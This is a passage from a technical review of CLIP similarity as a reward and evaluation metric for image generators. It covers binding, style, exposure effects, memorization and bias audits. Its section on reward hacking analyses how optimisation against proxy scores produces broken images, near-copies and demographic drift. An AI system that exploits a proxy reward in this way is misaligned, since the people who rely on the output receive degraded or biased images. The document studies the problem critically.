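CLIP-style models trained on enough combinations of attributes can also learn to bind attributes in new combinations. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) trained such models from scratch on synthetic scenes with up to two objects. Each object had C attributes with V possible values each, giving V^C different objects (64 for three attributes with four values each). The share of these objects in the training data ranged from 10% to 90%, and the models were tested on the rest. When the share was low, the models did about as well as one that only lists the attributes in a scene. When it was high, they recognised unseen objects almost perfectly, and they needed a smaller share when the total number of objects was larger. Web data are far less orderly, and the same paper found that the binding in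 ordinary CLIP did not extend to unseen combinations.

A generator that uses CLIP's score as a reward may therefore get weak guidance on an unusual prompt. The score can favour a picture with both a dog and a bus over one with only a dog, but it may barely change if the requested colours of the dog and the bus are swapped. None of these studies shows that CLIP gives the new combination itself a lower cosine similarity.

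### New styles

Most evidence on unfamiliar styles comes from people who tried CLIP as a reward and reported whether it worked. In *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation*, Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to draw by writing SVG, a code that describes a picture as lines, curves and filled shapes. They write that CLIP-based rewards were not effective for text prompts because the drawings fell far outside the distribution of natural images on which CLIP was trained, but they give no results from training with those rewards. They instead used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a generative vision-language model, to check whether each drawing matched its description.

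If CLIP's reward failed there, low scores for drawings in general cannot be the reason. The training method makes G drawings for each prompt and compares each one's reward with their average:

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (1/G) Σⱼ Rⱼ

Rᵢ is the reward for drawing i, and Aᵢ determines whether training makes such a drawing more or less likely. If CLIP scored every drawing 0.05 too low, the subtraction would remove the error. The reward would fail only if it ranked drawings of the same prompt badly or gave them nearly equal scores.

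In the paper's evaluation, a larger Qwen model rated from 0 to 5 how well each drawing fitted its description. The paper also reports CLIP scores, which are evidently cosines multiplied by 100. The table converts these back to cosines and compares the language model before and after training with the Qwen reward.

| Prompts in the test | Captions used in training | CLIP cosine, before → after | Qwen rating, before → after |
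|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr30k (photograph captions) | Flickr30k | 0.225 → 0.244 | 2.74 → 3.65 |
| MM-Icon | Flickr30k and icons in separate runs; icon run shown | 0.301 → 0.303 | 3.77 → 4.13 |
| MM-Illustration | Flickr30k | 0.291 → 0.291 | 3.63 → 3.95 |

On icons and illustrations, the CLIP score hardly changed while the rating rose. Rodriguez and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's bias towards natural images. But the reward and the rating came from models of the same family, so the language model may partly have learned to produce drawings that Qwen models rate highly. Human ratings of the same drawings would help decide between the two explanations.

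CLIP's ranking of drawings also has some value. On the icon prompts, 12 systems have both scores, and the correlation between the two is 0.70. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks first by a wide margin on both, and without it the correlation falls to 0.38.

The icon drawings also had fairly high cosines, around 0.30, compared with 0.20 to 0.28 for the image generators in the ImageReward comparison. The prompts were different, and perhaps the versions of CLIP were too, so this difference doesn't measure the effect of style. The icon scores do show that a drawing made of simple shapes can score well when the text describes something simple. The drawings for photograph captions scored much lower, perhaps because those captions describe busier scenes.

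The training data does include drawings. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found 8.34 million images in a reduced LAION that were closer to ImageNet-Sketch than anything in ImageNet's training set. Clip art is also common on the web, which may explain an earlier, more favourable result. Hessel and colleagues tested CLIPScore on Abstract-50S, a set of clip-art scenes in which two cartoon characters, Mike and Jenny, play sports or have picnics. CLIPScore did worse than metrics that use reference captions. It did far better than two baselines, one that always chose the longer caption and one that ran CLIPScore with the pictures shuffled. Each baseline agreed with human judgments 53% of the time, so CLIPScore must have used what the clip art showed.

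Simulated scenes give another mixed result. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents using the cosine between a rendered scene and a sentence as the reward. In MountainCar, a standard exercise, the agent has to drive a car to the top of a hill. The researchers could not train a successful agent on the usual version, which looks very plain. The reward was highest at roughly the right place, but it rose and fell too irregularly along the way to give the agent much guidance. After they added realistic textures to the car and the mountain, the agent succeeded every time under most of the settings they tried.

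The textures were not the only change that helped. Rocamonde and colleagues also wrote a second sentence that describes the scene without the goal, such as "a humanoid robot" for the goal "a humanoid robot kneeling". They then replaced the cosine with

R(s) = 1 − ½ ‖α · proj(s) + (1 − α) · s − g‖²

Here s is the image vector and g is the vector of the goal sentence, both scaled to length 1. The point proj(s) is the nearest point to s on the line through the two sentence vectors. When α is 0, the formula gives the ordinary cosine. As α approaches 1, it discards everything about the image except its position between "the usual scene" and "the goal". The reward in MountainCar became smooth only with both the textures and this correction.

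Rocamonde and colleagues suggest that realistic scenes work better because they are closer to CLIP's training data. But the textures also made the picture look more like a car on a mountain, so even a person who had never seen the game might have matched it to the sentence more easily. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the untextured version did worse because its style was unfamiliar or because it depicted the scene poorly. CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, is also a simple simulation, and the agent succeeded there without added textures.

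The same method taught a simulated humanoid robot five of eight poses with 100% success, including kneeling and doing the splits. It reached 64% for hands on hips and failed completely at standing on one leg and crossing the arms. One author judged success from 100 recordings per task. Few web photographs can show that robot in those positions, so CLIP can rank some unfamiliar scenes well enough to train an agent. Only the largest public CLIP model achieved this for the paper's four main example poses.

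Other researchers adapt CLIP to the look of a simulation. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) cites one example, CLIP4MC, a version of CLIP trained further on YouTube videos of the game Minecraft. The paper used CLIP without such further training to compute the reward for an agent with thousands of goals described in words.

Training on a greater variety of styles seems to help CLIP recognise objects in a new one. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, trained CLIP models on collections in which they controlled the styles and the objects that appeared in each style. Models needed this variety to recognise objects in a new style. But if the training data included a badly chosen set of objects in the test style, a model could do worse on the remaining objects than one that had never seen the style.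 One possible reason is that the model learns to associate the style with the few objects it saw.

### New subjects

A subject missing from the training data causes little trouble if the text doesn't name it. The 250 personal photographs included animals and city streets, and some of the animals had probably never appeared online. The captions described the animals in general terms, so CLIP could use what it had learned from others.

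CLIP's text encoder turns any string of letters into a vector, including a name absent from its training data, but training has not linked that name's vector to a face. The identity test by Hintersdorf and colleagues relies on this missing link, and it could not be as accurate as they report if CLIP often picked the right name for people outside the data. CLIP's ranking of possible names for a private person's portrait is therefore likely to be close to chance.

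Unfamiliar names can affect the score of a whole caption. On the news photographs in the CLIPScore paper, where 95% of captions name at least one person, place or organisation, CLIPScore matched human judgments only 65% of the time. For a picture of a room, CLIPScore preferred "The dining room at Elle Decor" to a caption that mentioned the Junior League of New York. The annotators chose the second caption because they had also seen the newspaper's own caption, which explained that the home was on a Junior League tour. More exposure in pretraining would not have helped much here, since the photograph doesn't show why the newspaper printed it. The 65% therefore reflects both names that CLIP had not learned and facts that no one could have read from the pictures.

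The effect of a new name on the level of the score is harder to predict. A caption such as "Anna Kowalczyk, boxer, in the ring" can still have a high cosine similarity with an image because "boxer" and "ring" match it. The unknown name might lower the score, or might make no difference if the rest of the caption fits.

Subjects that appeared after a certain date offer a way to measure this. Suppose an older CLIP model trained on data up to 2020 and a newer one on data up to 2024. Photographs of phones from 2018 and 2022, each with the correct name as its caption, would give four average cosines. The estimate of the exposure effect would be

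E = (new model, 2022 phones − new model, 2018 phones) − (old model, 2022 phones − old model, 2018 phones)

If the old model gave 0.27 for the 2018 phones and 0.24 for the 2022 phones, and the new model gave 0.31 and 0.30 (invented figures), E would be −0.01 − (−0.03) = 0.02. Comparing the phones within each model removes any constant difference between the models' scales. Newer phones may also be harder to photograph or describe, and comparing the two models removes that part of the gap if the difficulty lowers both models' scores by the same amount. No study described so far has made this comparison with raw scores.

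Personalised image generation poses a similar problem. A person may adapt a generator to their own dog with a few photographs and then ask for a picture of it on a beach. CLIP can score whether the result shows a dog and a beach, but the dog's name gives it no information about that dog's appearance, so a picture of a different dog of the same breed could score just as high. To judge the likeness, an evaluator has to compare the result with photographs of the dog, for example by taking the cosine between their image vectors. The evaluator also has to check against people's judgments whether that cosine distinguishes one dog from another.

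## What happens when a generator is optimised for the score

An exposure effect makes some CLIP scores too high or too low. When a system searches for high-scoring images, the effect can also change which images people receive. The size of this change depends on the search method and on whether the generator can produce the favoured images.

### Reward hacking

CLIP's score is a proxy reward, a measurable score that developers optimise in place of what they really want. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, use an existing formal definition of how this can fail. Let J(π, R) be the average reward R that a generator π earns. R is the true reward, R̃ is the proxy, and π_ref is the generator before optimisation. The proxy is hackable if

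J(π, R) < J(π_ref, R) for some π that maximises J(π, R̃)

A generator can have the best possible proxy score and still do worse on the true measure than the one the developers started with.

Whether a case counts as reward hacking depends on what the true reward includes. Suppose someone asks for "a boxer in the ring" and the optimised generator returns a near-copy of a famous photograph of Muhammad Ali. The picture fits the prompt, so the true reward would not fall if it covered only that. It would fall if it also covered the person's wish for a new picture, or for several different ones. Pretraining exposure could therefore distort a generator's output without lowering human ratings of single images.

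### Three ways to raise a score

Best-of-N selection leaves the generator unchanged, so it can only choose among pictures that the generator already makes.

Gradient ascent calculates how the score would respond to a small change in the generator's input, then makes the change that raises the score fastest. ReNO, for example, adjusts ε, the random noise that the generator turns into a picture. Abdel Magid and colleagues write each step as

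ε_next = ε + η ∇[K(ε) + λ R(G(ε, p), p)]

Here G(ε, p) is the picture generated for prompt p, R is its score, K keeps the noise within a normal range, η sets the step size and λ sets the weight of the reward. The generator's weights stay fixed, whereas other methods use the gradient to change them.

Reinforcement learning also changes the weights, but needs only the scores. Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO both build on a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Like the training for vector drawings described earlier, it compares each picture's reward with the average for its prompt, but it then divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, sets how strongly training favours or discourages the picture:

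Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

All three methods compare pictures for the same prompt, so an equal bonus for every picture cancels out, as it did for the drawings. Exposure matters here only if CLIP scores some pictures for a prompt above others because they, or their subjects, appeared more often in its training data. This can happen most easily when the prompt leaves the subject open, since "a boxer in the ring" fits both Muhammad Ali and an unknown boxer.

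### When one candidate resembles a famous image

Selecting pictures by score can greatly amplify a modest advantage, as an invented example shows. A generator makes eight equally good pictures for one prompt. Seven have scores drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.01. The eighth is a near-copy of a famous image, and its score is drawn from the same curve shifted to a mean of 0.33.

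| Average lead of the near-copy | Chance that it scores highest of eight |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% |
| 0.01 | 39% |
| 0.02 | 71% |
| 0.03 | 92% |

With a lead of 0.03, the near-copy wins about nine times in ten. Its chance without the lead would be one in eight.

The example assumes that one of the eight candidates is a near-copy, which may be rare. If one in every hundred of the generator's pictures is a near-copy, about 7% of the pictures chosen from groups of eight will be near-copies. For groups of 64, the number used in the ImageReward study's selection test, the share rises to about 37%, because a larger group is more likely to contain a near-copy, which the scorer then tends to choose. If the generator never produces near-copies, selection can't introduce them.

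### Small leads and large updates

In GRPO, the size of the lead can matter surprisingly little. Suppose the seven ordinary pictures in the example tie and the near-copy leads by d. The group's mean is then d/8 above the tied score, and its standard deviation is (√7/8)d. The near-copy's advantage is

A = (7d/8) / (√7 d/8) = √7 ≈ 2.65

The d cancels, so a lead of 0.0001 produces the same advantage as a lead of 0.03. Each of the other pictures gets an advantage of −0.38. Software often adds a small constant to the denominator, which shrinks the advantage when the lead is tiny. If the seven pictures keep their spread of 0.01 instead of tying, a near-copy at 0.33 gets an advantage of about 1.9.

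Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* that CLIP and HPS-v2.1 give very similar scores to different pictures for the same prompt. They illustrate this with sample images and their scores, but report no average spread over many prompts. In their worked example, CLIPScores of 0.360, 0.370, 0.380 and 0.390 give exactly the same four advantages as 0.366, 0.367, 0.368 and 0.369, although the wide gaps may reflect real differences and the narrow ones may be noise.

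A small exposure effect matters more when the candidates' scores are close together. If the ordinary candidates' scores varied by only 0.001, the near-copy would need an average lead of 0.003 to score highest 92% of the time. An effect too small to change how anyone interprets a single score could still determine which pictures a generator learns to make.

One remedy is to subtract the mean but not divide by the standard deviation, so that small leads produce small updates. He and colleagues found that this reduced the damage from optimisation in their experiments without removing it. Sun and colleagues go further and use

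Aᵢ = sign(Δr) × |Δr|^(1+γ)

where Δr is the picture's score minus the group's mean and γ is positive. They divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of the single prompt's group. With γ = 0.5, a lead ten times as large counts about 32 times as much, so training mostly ignores tiny differences.

They tested this on the image generator FLUX.1 Dev, using CLIP and HPS-v2.1 together as the reward. On GenEval, which checks objects, colours, counts and positions, the original generator scored 0.66. Training with DanceGRPO lowered this to 0.54, and the new method raised it to 0.67. On a benchmark with long prompts, however, the original generator scored highest at 69.22, followed by the new method at 68.32 and DanceGRPO at 65.72.

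The method relies on large leads being more trustworthy than small ones, which makes sense if the errors are random noise. But an exposure effect of 0.03 would be a large, consistent error, and the formula would amplify it relative to the smaller differences that reflect how well the pictures match the prompt.

### Who appears in optimised images

Abdel Magid and colleagues measured a related drift in the apparent race and gender of the people shown. Their prompts named one of 15 occupations but no race, such as a photo of a doctor working in a hospital. Generators rarely show some groups for such prompts, so the researchers first searched for noise that would produce, say, a Black female doctor without the prompt asking for one. They then ran ReNO for 100 steps on three fast generators: SDXL-Turbo, SD-Turbo and PixArt-α DMD.

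To classify race before and after optimisation, Abdel Magid and colleagues compared each picture's CLIP vector with average vectors for groups in the Chicago Face Database, a set of portraits whose subjects reported their own race and gender. They optimised separately for PickScore, ImageReward, HPS, CLIP and the LAION aesthetic predictor. Their neutral baseline was Incompression, a fixed formula that measures fine detail and has no training data. They describe it in the main paper as rewarding detail, but the formula in their supplement rewards pictures with little detail. In either version, the baseline shows how much drift can happen under a reward that was not trained on pictures of people.

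The table gives the share of pictures classified as White after optimisation. The last two columns average the three starting groups equally, and the final one comes from runs that minimised the reward instead of maximising it.

| Reward | Asian at the start | Black at the start | Latino at the start | Average, maximised | Average, minimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 93.2% | 86.1% | 88.5% | 89% | 25% |
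| ImageReward | 83.7% | 80.5% | 64.1% | 76% | 30% |
| CLIP | 40.1% | 32.8% | 35.9% | 36% | 14% |
| PickScore | 30.6% | 8.0% | 24.4% | 21% | 24% |
| Aesthetic predictor | 15.6% | 5.7% | 38.5% | 20% | 27% |
| Incompression (baseline) | 15.0% | 10.4% | 33.3% | 20% | 11% |

Optimising for HPS or ImageReward turned more than 80% of the pictures of Black people into pictures that the classifier labelled White. Pictures that started as White almost always kept that label. CLIP had a weaker effect, though still well above the baseline, and reversing the objective cut its average from 36% to 14%. The drift under CLIP is therefore unlikely to have come only from disturbing the noise. Optimising for CLIP also turned more than 26% of the pictures classified as female into ones classified as male, compared with over 39% for ImageReward.

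CLIP's pretraining alone probably doesn't explain the strongest result. HPS and PickScore both started from a large CLIP model, yet optimising for HPS moved 86% of the Black group to White, while optimising for PickScore moved 8%, slightly less than the baseline. The preference data used to fine-tune the two scorers may account for much of the difference. The strength of optimisation may also account for much of it, because ReNO's default settings give each reward its own weight and the rewards have different scales.

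Optimising for PickScore had a different side effect, an increase in sexual or otherwise unsafe pictures. On prompts that named a person's gender and sometimes an everyday activity, such as riding a bike, the share of these pictures rose by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. PickScore was trained on the choices of anonymous users of a web app, so their preferences are at least as plausible a cause as CLIP's pretraining.

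The measurements also depend on CLIP, because one CLIP model guided the search for the starting pictures and another classified the results. The search failed more often for some groups, leaving 1,114 White starting pictures, 461 Black, 147 Asian and 78 Latino. Because the search had pushed the noise towards people the generator rarely draws for these prompts, those starting pictures may have been easier to disturb. The baseline accounts for some of this only if it changed the noise about as much as the other rewards did.

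### Scores and occupational statistics

To find out where the drift came from, Abdel Magid and colleagues scored existing sets of pictures in which the people differ mainly in race or gender. This part of the audit covered PickScore, ImageReward, HPS, VQAScore and CLIP. For each scorer, dataset and prompt, they rescaled the scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 and fitted

score = β₀ + β₁ × race + β₂ × gender + β₃ × (race × gender) + error

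The coefficient β₂ is the gap between pictures of women and pictures of men. Of the 30 prompts with the largest gaps, an average of 27.4 across the scorers named an occupation. The effect was clearest for CausalFace, a set of face images. It was weaker in SocialCounterfactuals, perhaps because its pictures also show uniforms and workplaces, which help to identify the job.

They then compared each occupation's β₂ with the share of women in it, using US Bureau of Labor Statistics data. The scorers tended to score men higher for male-dominated occupations and women higher for female-dominated ones. The paper plots this relation for each scorer and dataset but reports no correlation coefficients in the text, so it doesn't establish whether the link is stronger for CLIP than for PickScore or HPS.

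Abdel Magid and colleagues interpret the pattern as a sign that reward models encode how common things are in the real world. However, labour statistics don't measure how often something appears in pretraining data. Web pictures of pilots or nurses may show a different mix of people from the workforce, since stock photography, news and films all involve different choices about whom to show. The correlation is therefore indirect evidence that concept frequency affects reward scores, and it isn't evidence about memorised images or famous individuals.

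The scorers also gave men higher scores for many occupations in which most workers are women, so the scores don't simply match the workforce. Women did not get higher scores for mostly male occupations. This asymmetry could come from training data that show men in most jobs, or from the tastes of the people who supplied the preference ratings. Counting how many men and women appear with each occupation in a public training set would help decide between these explanations.

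HPS and ImageReward ranked pictures of White people highest even for unflattering prompts, such as one describing a dishonest person. This could explain why optimisation shifted so many pictures towards White people, whatever the prompt asked for. CLIP generally ranked pictures of Black people last, although by smaller margins. VQAScore ranked White people highest for flattering descriptions and much lower for unflattering ones, which looks more like a learned stereotype than a general bonus for familiar faces.

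### Other ways to gain a high score

Optimised pictures can also score well for reasons that have little to do with exposure. CLIP may favour plain pictures, for instance. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, argue that its score behaves roughly like

CLIP(v, t) ≈ I(v; t) / √(I(t) × I(v))

I(v; t) is the information that picture v and text t share, and I(v) and I(t) are the total information in each. Adding scenery that the prompt doesn't mention raises I(v) without raising I(v; t), so the score falls. The formula is an approximation offered as an explanation and was not derived from CLIP's loss.

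Their test compared two pictures from Pick-a-Pic, one of which users had preferred, with a third that a newer generator made from a longer, more detailed version of the prompt. CLIP scored the detailed picture above the users' preferred one in 52.8% of cases. This is close to chance, so it is better evidence that CLIP fails to reward detail than that it usually penalises it. The test treats the detailed picture as the best because of how it was made, but some users may have liked the simpler one more.

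When Ba and colleagues used gradients from CLIP's score to adjust Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, the average aesthetic score fell from 6.293 to 5.175, and a measure of detail based on JPEG compression fell from 313 to 280. They mark the run as a crash. If a CLIP reward pushed a generator towards simple, centred objects on white backgrounds, the results might resemble much-copied stock photographs even if CLIP had never seen them, so a bias towards plain pictures would be easy to confuse with an exposure effect.

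Optimisation can also produce broken pictures. Hong and colleagues trained the generator Janus-Pro separately with HPS, an object detector, a model that checks whether the picture fits the prompt, and HPS combined with the detector. Each time, the generator began to produce structural faults such as duplicated limbs, distorted tennis rackets and a human body merged with a bear's head. Under HPS it also drifted towards over-saturated colours, and its results began to collapse after about 1,200 training steps.

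They then built 202 pairs of pictures, each with a faulty picture and a fault-free one for the same prompt. HPS scored the fault-free picture higher in 108 pairs (53%), which is indistinguishable from guessing. The aesthetic predictor did so in only 84 pairs (42%), and ImageReward in 68%. The study used HPS to represent rewards built on CLIP and did not test the original CLIP score, so it does not show whether CLIP itself misses these faults as often.

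*FASTER* (Zhou, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct example for CLIP, in which they tried to add sunglasses to a photograph. Optimising the CLIP score raised it from 0.223 to 0.356, but no sunglasses appeared. A different editing method did add them, yet that picture scored only 0.271. This is a single example, and the scores are evidently raw cosines. The increase of 0.133 is more than four times the near-copy's lead in the worked example.

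A broader comparison in the same study supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. Over 300 facial edits, the new editor averaged a CLIP score of 0.354, compared with 0.265 for the next-best method. It also had the best ImageReward result, but its HPSv2 score of 0.2533 was among the lowest of the seven methods, which ranged from 0.2531 to 0.2573.

An exposure effect would draw the generator towards pictures well represented in CLIP's pretraining data. He and colleagues instead attribute reward hacking to pictures outside the data on which the scorer is reliable, where it may give high scores for no good reason. The merged bodies and missing sunglasses fit this explanation better.

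Which kind of drift dominates probably depends on the method. Best-of-N selection chooses among pictures that the generator already makes, so a preference for familiar ones could visibly affect the results. Gradient ascent can find unusual pictures with much higher scores, so an exposure effect of a few hundredths may hardly matter. CLIP's failure as a reward for vector drawings also suggests that its scores can be misleading for unfamiliar images. None of the optimisation experiments described here measured whether the pictures moved closer to famous or much-copied images, so they neither confirm nor rule out such a drift under a CLIP reward.

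### Penalties for leaving the original generator

The usual defence against reward hacking is to penalise the generator for moving away from its original behaviour. Developers maximise

average of R̃(x) − β × D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the new generator's distribution of pictures differs from the original one, and β sets the strength of the penalty. He and colleagues give the best possible solution as

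p*(x) = (1/Z) × π_ref(x) × exp(R̃(x)/β)

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The new probability of a picture is its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its score. Pictures that the original generator almost never made therefore stay rare unless their scores are very high. This protects against strange pictures with undeserved scores, but it gives much less protection against pictures that the generator has memorised.

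Suppose a near-copy and a bizarre, faulty picture each score 0.03 above all the other pictures for a prompt. The original generator makes the near-copy once in a hundred attempts and the faulty picture once in a million. Applying the formula to each case separately gives these shares. The figures are again invented.

| β | Near-copy, originally 1% | Faulty picture, originally 0.0001% |
|---|---|---|
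| 0.1 | 1.3% | 0.00013% |
| 0.03 | 2.7% | 0.0003% |
| 0.01 | 17% | 0.002% |
| 0.005 | 80% | 0.04% |

A strong penalty limits the damage by keeping the near-copy's share close to its original 1%, but it cannot reduce that share below 1% while the near-copy scores higher than the alternatives. Under a weaker penalty that still suppresses the faulty picture, the near-copy comes to dominate the output. The penalty would also limit the share of a new and original picture that had the same high score but a low starting probability.

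The generator and the scorer may well have memorised some of the same images, because Stable Diffusion and some versions of CLIP were trained on LAION's English image-text pairs. These versions include the one that Abdel Magid and colleagues used to search for starting pictures. Penalising the optimised generator for departing from the original would help to preserve behaviour such as Stable Diffusion's exact reproduction of the Stallone photograph.

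Group normalisation weakens the penalty further. If the scores for a prompt have a standard deviation of 0.01, dividing by it turns a lead of 0.03 into a lead of 3. A β of 0.04 then restrains the generator about as much as a β of 0.0004 would with raw cosines, though the exact figure changes as training alters the standard deviation.

The penalty reduced general damage when He and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with GenEval as the reward. Without a penalty, the GenEval score rose from 0.63 to 0.95, but a measure of variety among the pictures fell from 21.84 to 15.6, and HPSv3, a human-preference score they did not optimise, fell from 9.70 to 6.73. With β at 0.01 and no division by the standard deviation, variety barely changed, at 21.73, and HPSv3 rose to 10.17, but GenEval reached only 0.81.

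Their own method, GARDO, tries to keep both benefits by penalising only about 10% of the pictures. It picks those that the reward ranks much higher than two other scorers do:

U(x) = w(R̃(x)) − average of w(R̂ₙ(x))

Here w is the share of other pictures in the batch that x outscores, and the R̂ₙ are the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. GARDO reached 0.95 on GenEval, with a variety score of 24.95 and an HPSv3 score of 9.27. However, none of these tests used CLIP's score as the reward, and applying the method to memorised images is an inference from its formulas.

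If the reward were CLIP's score, the check could miss a familiar image. The aesthetic predictor uses CLIP's image vectors, and ImageReward builds on BLIP, which has its own pretraining data. If all three scorers rank a famous photograph highly, U stays low and the photograph is not penalised. The check works best when the scorers make different mistakes, but shared exposure could cause them to make the same one.

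GARDO also replaces the reference generator with the current one from time to time, so that the penalty does not hold back progress. Each replacement would let a near-copy's share grow further. In the example with β at 0.03, if training reached the best solution each time, the share would rise from 1% to 2.7% before the first replacement, to about 7% before the second and to about 17% before the third.

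The method also rewards variety. It multiplies each positive advantage by the picture's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group, measured with DINOv3, an image model that does not use captions. If a group contains two copies of the same photograph, this greatly reduces the advantage of both. But if a group contains one near-copy of a photograph and seven pictures that resemble each other, the near-copy would keep more of its advantage than any other picture, because it is the least similar to the rest.

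## What happens when the score is used to evaluate

Researchers also use CLIP's score to compare finished systems, including systems that nobody trained on it. An exposure effect distorts such a comparison only if it differs between the systems' outputs. Let m be the part of a score that reflects the match and e the exposure effect. The gap between systems A and B is then

s_A − s_B = (m_A − m_B) + (e_A − e_B)

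When two captioning systems describe the same photograph, any bonus from pretraining exposure to that photograph raises both scores equally and doesn't affect the comparison. A bonus for a famous name, however, favours one system if only its caption contains the name. Similarly, when two image generators draw the same boxer, a bonus for the boxer cancels out, but a bonus for a much-copied photograph of him favours one generator if only that generator reproduces it. This assumes that exposure adds a fixed amount to the score. If exposure instead raised every score for a subject by 10%, the gap between the two systems would grow by 10%, but the same system would still lead.

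Averaging over many prompts dilutes the effect. If a generator copies training images for 2% of the prompts and CLIP scores each copy 0.03 too high, the generator's average rises by only 0.0006. If every prompt in the test triggered copying, the average would rise by 0.03.

### Names and facts in news captions

The news-caption test in the CLIPScore paper compares two captions, written by different models, for each of 106 photographs from *New York Times* articles. Any bonus for the photograph applies to both captions, so only differences between them, such as names and facts, can affect the result. CLIPScore agreed with human choices 65% of the time, far less often than METEOR (93%) and BLEU-4 (91%), two metrics that count matching words.

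The size of this gap is weak evidence about exposure. For each photograph, about 20 people picked the caption closer to the newspaper's own. METEOR and BLEU-4 also measure closeness to the newspaper's caption, whereas CLIPScore compares captions only with the picture. The sample is also small. If the 65% is a share of the 106 photographs, its margin of error is about nine percentage points.

Hessel and colleagues found that CLIPScore did well when the picture contained enough information to identify the correct caption. For instance, it scored a caption dated 1933 higher than one dated 1977 for a black-and-white photograph. It also recognised Muhammad Ali in the same test, which shows that CLIP can use what it has learned about a famous person to pick a correct caption. CLIP would be biased towards fame if it gave a higher score to a famous name that is wrong, such as "Muhammad Ali" for a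 portrait of a local boxer, or if it scored a correct famous name higher than an equally correct obscure one. The paper doesn't separate the results by how well known the people were, so it doesn't show whether CLIP has this bias.

CLIPScore can also penalise a caption for including a fact that no picture could confirm, as with the Junior League caption. A captioning system might therefore score better by leaving out such facts, along with any names that CLIP hasn't learned.

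### Scoring images after copying has stopped

Stable Diffusion reproduces some training images whenever it is given certain prompts. Researchers have tried to prevent this by adding random words to the prompt, altering the prompt's vectors, weakening the generator's attention to particular words or changing the random noise it starts from. They usually judge the result with SSCD, a copy-detection score that measures how closely the new image resembles the training image, and CLIP's score, which measures how well the new image fits the prompt. *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2024) used both scores, and *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026) still ranks methods by plotting one against the other.

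If CLIP overrates a copied image because the image was common in CLIP's training data, the score will fall when the copying stops, even if the new image fits the prompt equally well. The evaluation would then treat the removal of this bias as a loss of quality.

The table gives scores for Stable Diffusion 1.4 before and after mitigation. The scores come from *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026), *MemBench* (Hong, Oh and Sung, 2024) and *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (Kim and No, 2026). Ranges cover different methods or settings. Template copies reproduce a training image's layout but may change details such as its colours.

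| Study | Prompts | SSCD, before → after | CLIP score, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *You Don't Need All That Attention* | 72 that trigger exact copies | 0.875 → 0.079–0.328 | 0.346 → 0.256–0.282 |
| *You Don't Need All That Attention* | 143 that trigger template copies | 0.776 → 0.479–0.617 | 0.219 → 0.184–0.188 |
| Hong, Oh and Sung | 3,000 that trigger copies of either kind | 0.641 → 0.096–0.497 | 0.273 → 0.242–0.270 |
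| Kim and No | 458 that trigger exact copies | 0.95 → 0.08–0.14 | 0.32 → 0.31–0.32 |

Kim and No give no scores for the unaltered generator on these prompts, so the "before" figures in the last row come from images made with a small change to the prompt's vectors that left the copying intact. Their SSCD figures also compare each image with the generator's original output instead of the training image.

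The first row fits the idea of an exposure bonus best. Exact copies scored 0.346, while the same generator averaged 0.299 on a sample of ordinary training prompts. All six mitigation methods brought the score below 0.299. But the two averages come from different prompts, and in the other studies the prompts that trigger copying scored lower than ordinary ones. Hong, Oh and Sung report 0.273 for prompts that trigger copying and 0.321 for ordinary COCO captions, and Kim and No report about 0.32 and 0.35.

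The size of the drop also depends on how the researchers chose each method's settings. For each method, *You Don't Need All That Attention* reports the setting that copied least while keeping the CLIP score above a floor. For template copies, the floor was 0.186, which is 15% below the score before mitigation. All six methods ended within about 0.002 of that floor, so the selection rule largely determined the size of the drop. For exact copies, the floor was 0.254, which is 15% below the score for ordinary prompts. A floor 15% below the copies' own score would have been 0.294, and every setting in the first row would have failed. Basing the floor on the copies' inflated score could lead researchers to reject methods that work.

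Hong, Oh and Sung tested one method at several strengths, which helps separate the effect of removing copies from other damage. At a moderate setting, the share of images counted as copies (SSCD above 0.5) fell from 45.1% to 1.5%, while the CLIP score fell by 0.009. The next stronger setting removed almost all of the remaining copies but lowered the score by another 0.022. If the score fell mainly because the copies were familiar to CLIP, most of the fall should have come at the moderate setting, when most of the copies disappeared. The larger second drop looks more like damage from too strong an intervention. If the first drop came only from the images that stopped being copies, it amounts to about 0.02 for each of them, and some of that may be a real loss of fit.

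They also searched the web for images using the same prompts. The search results had an average CLIP score of 0.310, higher than the generator's copies, and an SSCD similarity of only 0.088 to the copied images. An image therefore doesn't have to be a copy to score well on these prompts. But CLIP may have trained on some of the search results too, so this comparison doesn't show how an unfamiliar image would score.

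The prompts may also explain the low starting score in this test. Hong, Oh and Sung used an algorithm to replace words in known prompts and kept the versions that seemed likely to trigger copying. Their 3,000 prompts lead to only 151 different images, and many of the altered prompts may describe those images poorly. Even if CLIP had trained on such an image many times, it would rarely have trained on the image with that text.

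### Other reasons for the falling score

Several other studies report the same trade-off. *Detecting and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models through Anisotropy of the Log-Probability* (2026) reports that images closer to the training image tend to have higher CLIP and aesthetic scores. The aesthetic predictor uses CLIP's image vectors, so the higher aesthetic scores are weak support.

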